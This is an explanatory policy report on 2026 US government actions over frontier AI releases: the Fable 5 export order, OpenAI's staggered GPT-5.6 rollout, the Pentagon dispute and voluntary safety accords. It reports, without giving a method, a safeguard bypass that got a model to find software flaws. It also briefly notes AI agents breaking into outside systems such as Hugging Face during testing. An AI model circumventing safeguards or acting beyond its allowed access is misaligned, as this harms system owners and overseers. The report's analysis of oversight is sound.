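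In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also published four commitments of its own. It will give designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for testing. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it would be wrong to treat all of them as conditions for redeploying Fable 5.

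### The dispute over the risk

The administration gave several reasons. Sacks wrote that the bypass undermined the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that something enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" was hard to call anything but serious. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Others objected to how Anthropic had responded. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

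Lutnick gave another reason in the letter, citing an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. This is compatible with what Sacks wrote, since a foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary account could exploit a weak safeguard. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the bypass.

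Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. *FY27 BIS Budget*, the prepared statement (Kessler, 2026), does not mention Anthropic, so the defence came in answers to questions. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that such assessments are the job of another part of the department and named CAISI.

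That answer does not establish whether CAISI examined the bypass before the order was issued. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the testers Kessler referred to thought highly of the safeguards in place on 12 June. However, only Anthropic has reported this opinion, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

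Anthropic argued that the gap was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 would do little good if they could get the same help elsewhere.

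Anthropic had also set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets past the filters only within this margin may therefore reach routine defensive work but not the dangerous abilities. Anthropic said Amazon's finding fell within the margin. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

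This is good evidence about what the researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what others might have obtained by developing the technique further. The same small gap in safeguards is more worrying when the model can hack better than almost any human. An administration official drew a similar distinction, telling Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. It also warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt almost all frontier releases, because every developer's safeguards have them.

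The government's action on 30 June supports Anthropic on that last point, since officials let Fable 5 return without a guarantee that nobody would bypass it again. Officials may still have been right to want this particular gap closed first, but they could have sought that without demanding a shutdown within 90 minutes, and none of the evidence they have made public explains the urgency.

Some observers suspected another motive for the order because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial less convincing by publicly celebrating the order. A judge ruled the supply-chain label illegal in August, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

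There was also no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a bypass on how much it lets the user do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. If such a scale had existed in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same questions.

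### Whether the order was lawful

BIS had often sent is-informed letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

Just Security and the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* on the legal site Lawfare, published before anyone outside the government and Anthropic could study the letter, so they had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) could test the argument against the letter's text. The government needed three claims to hold.

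#### A model is something that export law can control

Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, are the part of a model that best fits these categories. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights would hardly affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The control would mainly affect foreign employees who handle the weights, perhaps including some of the people needed to repair the safeguard.

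Rozenshtein suggested that the government might instead be controlling what the model writes. If Fable 5 explained how to use a controlled hacking tool, the explanation could itself count as technology. The published text gives this theory little support. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the models, not to particular outputs, and named no controlled items that the outputs might help someone build. Mayer Brown found the same omission and wrote that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

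The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, and the Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. That defence is hard to reconcile with the company's other good argument, that customers use the model without ever receiving it. A court could probably accept that export controls can cover weights, but that alone would not justify cutting off customers who never receive them.

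#### Letting someone use a model is an export

This claim has the least support. A Fable 5 customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the model's design or its source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the firm published its analysis on 30 June.

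In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power to control such access. The bill is fairly good evidence of this but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.

The government's best reply is that giving customers access to a model might amount to releasing the technology if they can extract much of the model through its answers. In "distillation", someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can often work back from a finished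 program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, read the published letter and concluded it was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept serving its ordinary customers. But it would have had to rely on a lawyer's reading of the letter hours after senior officials had demanded a shutdown. A mistake could have led to prosecution, so the order took the model off the market even though its legal effect was doubtful.

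#### Commerce can impose the control at once, by letter

Lutnick cited a provision of the 2018 act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House challenged his use of the provision in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice set out in the act before treating the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip them.

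Kessler later told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Kessler explained that BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments about licence applications but does not necessarily do so about is-informed letters. This account of BIS's usual practice doesn't settle whether the models first had to go through the process for identifying emerging technologies.

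Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. This provision fits an urgent letter better, but it is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern some factual basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

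Officials could argue that only a worldwide control would work, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account in Portugal under a false name. That might justify covering Portuguese customers, but it is a much weaker reason for barring Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company knows.

Before the letter was published, Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. Two days after publication, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter's text had ruled out some of the more promising legal theories for the order, though Commerce could have offered others in court. The Harvard Law Review essay considered the president's emergency sanctions powers and found them an even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".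 A challenger could also have argued that the order restricted protected speech.

### What remains of the precedent

No court has ruled on these arguments or on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic negotiated, and the only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada. Legion sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, but dropped the case after Fable 5 returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The next developer to receive such a letter could raise the same objections, but would still have to comply or risk penalties while a court considered them.

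The episode set a precedent in practice. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, since its review process is voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the pathway in the June order. This is some of the strongest evidence that pre-release review is less voluntary than the order's wording suggests. Kessler's answer is consistent with the order, which leaves BIS's other powers intact, but a developer would reasonably take it as a warning.

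Testing a model with the government before release does not guarantee that a developer will avoid an order. Anthropic worked with government testers for weeks before launching Fable 5, but it still received an order after new information reached officials two days after the launch. Testing before release may well make an order less likely, but to make one very unlikely, officials would also have to say what kind of later discovery justifies a recall.

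Kessler gave mixed signals about public rules for evaluating frontier models across the industry. Asked about such rules, Kessler said "I think that's going to happen" and described the controls on Anthropic as a step towards common standards, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. But at the same hearing, Kessler told a Republican member that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August whether it would use export controls again on foreign nationals inside the United States, and what notice and appeal a company would get.

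No later is-informed letter against an AI model appears to have become public. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't sent one. The order to Anthropic became known quickly because hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model they could already use. If BIS sent a similar letter about an unreleased model, customers might notice only a later launch.

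## Informal pressure and the staggered release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners instead of the public. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 twelve days earlier under an export-control order, but OpenAI had received no order. It had agreed to hold back at the request of federal officials. Three weeks before the announcement, Altman had gone to Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

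### When a request becomes pressure

Suppose an official wants a developer to postpone a launch by two weeks. The official is giving advice if they only pass on information, such as a new way around a common type of filter, and leave the decision to the developer. Arguing that the developer ought to wait is persuasion, as long as the developer can disagree without suffering for it. Offering something in return, such as free help from government testers, is bargaining. With a legal order, such as an is-informed letter, the developer must comply or face penalties, but it at least knows what the order requires and can try to challenge it.

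Informal pressure is a government request that has no legal order behind it but that a company may have reason to fear refusing. It may be worded the same way as persuasion. A company has more reason to fear refusing "We'd like you to wait two weeks" when the official making the request can take its other products off the market than when the official has no power over it.

Bargaining becomes pressure when officials offer only to refrain from harming a developer. A developer that turns down a new contract is no worse off. But if officials would respond to a refusal by telling the developer's other customers to leave, they are threatening the developer, even if they call it a negotiation.

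Outsiders seldom hear these conversations, so they have to judge from the circumstances whether a request carried a threat. They can consider who made the request, what powers that person or close colleagues hold, and what officials said would follow a refusal. They can also look at what happened to companies that refused before, because officials who have already punished one company may not need to threaten the next. These signs can mislead, since a powerful official may mean only to give advice, and a nervous executive may hear a threat that nobody intended.

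### How OpenAI came to stagger the release

The request came from two White House offices, Sean Cairncross's on cybersecurity and Michael Kratsios's on science and technology, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

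OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the level of hacking ability it classes as critical.

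Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman about the model on the Wednesday that Altman told staff about the preview. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to ensure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* gives a harsher version, in which Lutnick called to warn Altman against a public release without agencies' approval. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither mentions a penalty. But Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier, so Altman probably knew what the Commerce Department could do.

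#### Approving customers or commenting on a list

Altman told staff in a memo on Thursday, 25 June, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns* (2026). He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI's public announcement the next day was milder. In it, the company said it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that, according to OpenAI, the company sent names to officials, who gave feedback.

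These descriptions could all be of the same emails. The government had a veto if OpenAI couldn't add a customer that officials disliked; otherwise, it was only commenting. Roytburg and Nolan also report that the first users were customers the government had approved, which fits Altman's memo better than the public announcement. About 20 organisations took part at first, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them.

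#### When the preview began and who ended it

OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was "beginning" the restricted preview, and that is the best start date to use. Some reports give the impression that the preview had already begun when Altman told staff about it on 24 June or when the press reported it on 25 June. OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, so the preview lasted 13 days.

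It is harder to establish who cleared the models for general release. OpenAI said it had received a green light from "US government leadership" (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, 2026). A source told Axios that the go-ahead followed testing by CAISI, and that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) names Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the senior officials involved.

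A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." The official cited the June order's ban on mandatory licensing.

The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had held its models back because officials asked it to, and it needed to know when they were satisfied. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if CAISI ran the tests and senior officials then told OpenAI they no longer objected. In that case, OpenAI could reasonably call the message a green light even though the White House could truthfully say it was not a permit.

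Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, so it is unclear whether the preview prevented harm by letting officials find a serious weakness in the safeguards or delayed public access for minor changes. Altman approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" and expected the next release to go more smoothly. In its June announcement, however, OpenAI had written that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems.

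### The July reports on who gets early access

On 17 July, eight days after the general release, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models before the public could (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of a similar programme called Daybreak.

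The new arrangement was called "Gold Eagle". According to Quartz (2026), a central government body would decide which partners joined a model's rollout, and developers would need its agreement before adding any. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

The index of records withheld from Protect Democracy partly supports the reports. It shows that officials were approving trusted partners for an unidentified developer's model by 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, but it does not show whether they ever rejected a partner.

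The White House could have a veto over preview partners and still truthfully deny having one over the release date. In practice, a veto over partners can also delay the release. A developer that wants a hundred hospitals and banks to help find faults cannot finish its preview until officials have reviewed the list of partners.

### What officials could do to a company that refused

The government's most obvious leverage is its spending as a customer. OpenAI had announced an agreement in February to supply AI to the Pentagon, so it had government business to lose. Its commercial business was more exposed to export controls, because an order like the one against Anthropic could take a model away from every customer worldwide. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, compared this power to a "Sword of Damocles" over every laboratory and predicted that unexplained use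 of it would make companies slow their releases.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had also shown the industry what could happen to a company that refused the government. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about a release date. The best account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

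In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. Hegseth also raised the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

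Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood.

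#### How the dispute stands in court

The department made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, as it explains in a court brief (Anthropic, 2026). It challenged one before Lin in San Francisco and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no fair chance to respond first. The government's own statements undermined its case. The official negotiating with Anthropic had emailed Amodei about a contract on 4 March, writing "I think we are very close here", two days after signing the memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

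The August ruling covered only one of the two designations. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems was a security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a company a supply-chain risk and that contractors are less certain where they stand.

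The rulings can coexist because they concern different powers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit's decision supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Lin had accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could order contractors to cut all ties with one. Either ruling could still change, because in late September Anthropic was considering further review of its loss, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

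OpenAI had to decide in June, before either final ruling. It knew by then that officials had carried out a threat against a competitor within days and that a judge had blocked part of the punishment about four weeks later.

### What the law says about coercion by request

The Supreme Court's main cases on informal government pressure concern the First Amendment, which stops the government from suppressing speech. It also stops officials from coercing a private company into suppressing speech for them.

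*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited one distributor to ask what it had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the titles. Four publishers sued, and Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice, which distributors could legally ignore. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

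In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. It alleged that, while in office, she had told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that the department would be less interested in their breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. The test is whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges can consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The threat doesn't have to be explicit, and no single factor decides the case.

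In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case six to three without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. The plaintiffs had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removals, or that they were likely to suffer the same harm again.

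#### The GPT-5.6 request under these tests

Hegseth's demand to Anthropic makes a useful comparison, because in that case the threat was explicit:

| | Demand to Anthropic, February 2026 | Request to OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The Defense Secretary, in person | Two White House offices; the Commerce Secretary also spoke to Altman |
| What they could do | Stop buying Claude and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The White House offices could not block a release, but the Commerce Department could send an export-control letter |
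| What they said would follow a refusal | Designation, or compulsion under the Defense Production Act | No penalty in the published accounts, though one account describes a warning |
| What had happened to companies that refused | The department punished Anthropic within days | Officials had acted against Anthropic in February, March and June |

A sensible executive in Altman's position could well have feared the consequences of refusing, since Lutnick had the power to impose them and had just used it. OpenAI wrote that it was accepting the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which makes most sense if it expected a refusal to lead to something worse. It is therefore fair to call the request informal pressure, even if everyone was polite.

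On the public evidence, OpenAI would probably have had a weak case that the pressure was unlawful. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and officials seem to have worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to other people's computers, not about any opinion it might express. OpenAI could reply that software and the text a model writes are forms of expression. But it would have to show that officials were trying to suppress that expression, and a court might accept the risk of hacking as a legitimate reason for the request.

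A customer left out of the preview could also have sued, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*, but would have had difficulty establishing standing under *Murthy*. OpenAI's statement that it acted "at their request" would have helped show that the government was responsible, but the company also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including doubts about how people might combine the model with other tools. Because the preview ended after 13 days, the customer would also have needed to show that a similar exclusion was likely to happen again.

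Without a free speech claim, a developer has few other legal options. It could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but courts normally review only final agency actions, and the government would argue that a phone call about a voluntary delay is not a final action.

OpenAI's legal position might have been stronger if it had refused and officials had punished it. In a retaliation case like the one Lin decided, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Anthropic succeeded largely because officials had complained in writing about its public statements. A developer that quietly launched against officials' wishes would have less speech to point to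 than one that had publicly explained its refusal, though speaking publicly might also make punishment more likely.

### Why a company may prefer not to sue

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March and got a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Seventeen days is fast for a federal court, but it is longer than the entire GPT-5.6 preview, which took 13. Courts can also take much longer. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, even though it thought Anthropic would likely "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court did not rule until late September, when it decided against Anthropic.

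A lawsuit could also have made matters worse for OpenAI. If a judge had ordered officials to stop asking for a delay, the Commerce Department might have sent an export-control letter, which OpenAI would have had to obey at once. The company would also soon need the same officials' cooperation on a procedure for later releases, which it was helping them design. If that procedure turned out to be quick, it would be worth more to OpenAI than two weeks of sales.

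Waiting may also have hurt OpenAI less than usual, because Fable 5, its main rival's best model, was off the market until 1 July and could not take customers during the first part of the preview. This is an inference from the dates, since OpenAI has not given it as a reason.

Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designations, which had no end date, threatened billions of dollars of revenue and came with public abuse from the president. It negotiated over the June export order, under which it could hope to have its models back within weeks if it satisfied officials about the safeguards. Developers will probably rarely challenge a short, polite request in court, so judges will have few chances to rule on how far officials can go with such requests.

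### The case for asking

Informal requests have advantages when a technology changes faster than the rules. OpenAI began its limited preview two days after Altman told staff about it. An agency that had to propose a rule, collect comments and publish a final version would still have been drafting when GPT-5.6 reached the public. The procedure under the June order was not due until August, so officials worried about the model in June could ask for a delay, issue an order or do nothing.

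OpenAI's customers also fared better than Anthropic's. Officials raised their concerns before the launch, so nobody lost a model they had already built into their work. Around 20 organisations could use GPT-5.6 in the meantime, and OpenAI planned to expand the list within a week. The export-control order took Fable 5 from everyone for 19 days, including people using it to find and fix security flaws. If officials were going to intervene anyway, most businesses would prefer the approach taken with OpenAI.

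A request is also easier to drop if it proves to be a mistake, because officials do not have to repeal a rule or admit that an order was unlawful, and the company can just launch. Officials may find it easier to explain a sensitive threat in a private meeting, although OpenAI's customers then cannot judge whether the threat justified the wait.

Critics worry about how much of this depends on trust. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, told Fortune's Roytburg and Nolan that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime". Officials can make a request quickly partly because they don't have to publish their reasons, apply the same standard to the next company or set an end date. OpenAI could afford to send engineers to Washington, and its chief executive could speak directly to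 the Commerce Secretary. A smaller developer with an equally capable model might not know which official to ask whether it could launch.

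## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

The request that led to the 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 concerned one family of models, but developers have also made broader promises about how they will test, guard and oversee all their frontier models. Although no law required it, six companies signed such a pledge at the White House in September 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new ones, also without being legally required to.

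### How firmly a promise binds

A voluntary commitment is a promise that the law did not require a company to make. For example, a developer might promise to give federal testers every new frontier model two weeks before launch. How easily it can back out depends on where it made the promise.

A company can rewrite a promise in its own published policy without anyone's consent, though critics may complain and some states require an explanation.

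Backing out of a voluntary commitment is harder for a company that signed it alongside its rivals at a government's invitation. The company can't change the text on its own, and its rivals may stop complying too. The officials who announced the deal will be embarrassed, though they still have no legal claim against the company.

A developer's commitment is firmest when it was made to end an enforcement action, because the authority can act again if the developer breaks it. Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 over its privacy practices, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Anthropic's June commitments to the Commerce Department are similar, since Commerce reserved the right to bring back the export controls if the company broke its commitments. These commitments were voluntary only in that Anthropic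 could have refused to make them and left its models offline.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

President Biden's White House announced the first joint commitments on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the text. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

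The companies promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous behaviour, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what each significant new model could do. The White House described the testing as happening before release, so this promise came closest to a rule about launches. But the commitments didn't specify how long the tests should take or what result should stop a launch.

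In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score how well the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The low scores are better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies were keeping their promises than that companies were breaking them. A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may have had excellent security that it didn't disclose, perhaps for good reason. Because outsiders couldn't check the promises, the promises are a poor guide to what a developer will do.

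### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newer pledge has two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the title under which President Trump published it.

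The two-page document deals mostly with how a company checks itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A model that has begun breaking into outside computers during its tests can illustrate how they work.

1. The developer's internal controls should detect this. They are supposed to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They also cover biological and chemical risks.
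2. An internal team checks that the controls are working. If the monitoring software missed the break-ins, this team should find out why and see that somebody fixes it.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they found.

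The example is realistic, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed similar incidents before they signed. Duball notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An independent board committee might have heard those concerns if someone had passed them on.

#### Who signed

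Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. A headline linked in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) indicates that Microsoft and Amazon did not. Both had joined the 2023 commitments. They also sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so some customers get a signatory's model from a company that didn't sign.

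The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They committed to the measures even though they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn them into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start".

#### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Duball, nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the FTC, which would be the obvious federal agency to pursue a company for misleading its customers.

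A promise without legal force can still influence a company if breaking it hurts the company in other ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from recruiting. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits who chose the company for a particular safety practice to tell the employers they turned down. After a few such conversations, Amodei writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance.

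Officials could also hold a broken promise against a company the next time it wanted something from them. This informal pressure would work best against companies that depend on the government's goodwill.

Both kinds of consequence follow only if somebody notices the breach. The external auditors may not help much, because in Mascellino's account they report to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor found serious faults, the developer could keep them private unless another rule required disclosure.

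#### The first deadlines

The September text contained no dates. Shortly after the signing, Trump set up a task force on AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported, and on 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on some. Stan lists them from a White House statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
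| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check on compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

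It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor and formed a team by 1 January. The later deadlines are looser, and no deadline requires the auditor to finish the audit. Each company is to have its own internal standards, so six companies could adopt six different sets, and they need only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The order is also slightly odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor is supposed to check.

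#### What this means for release dates

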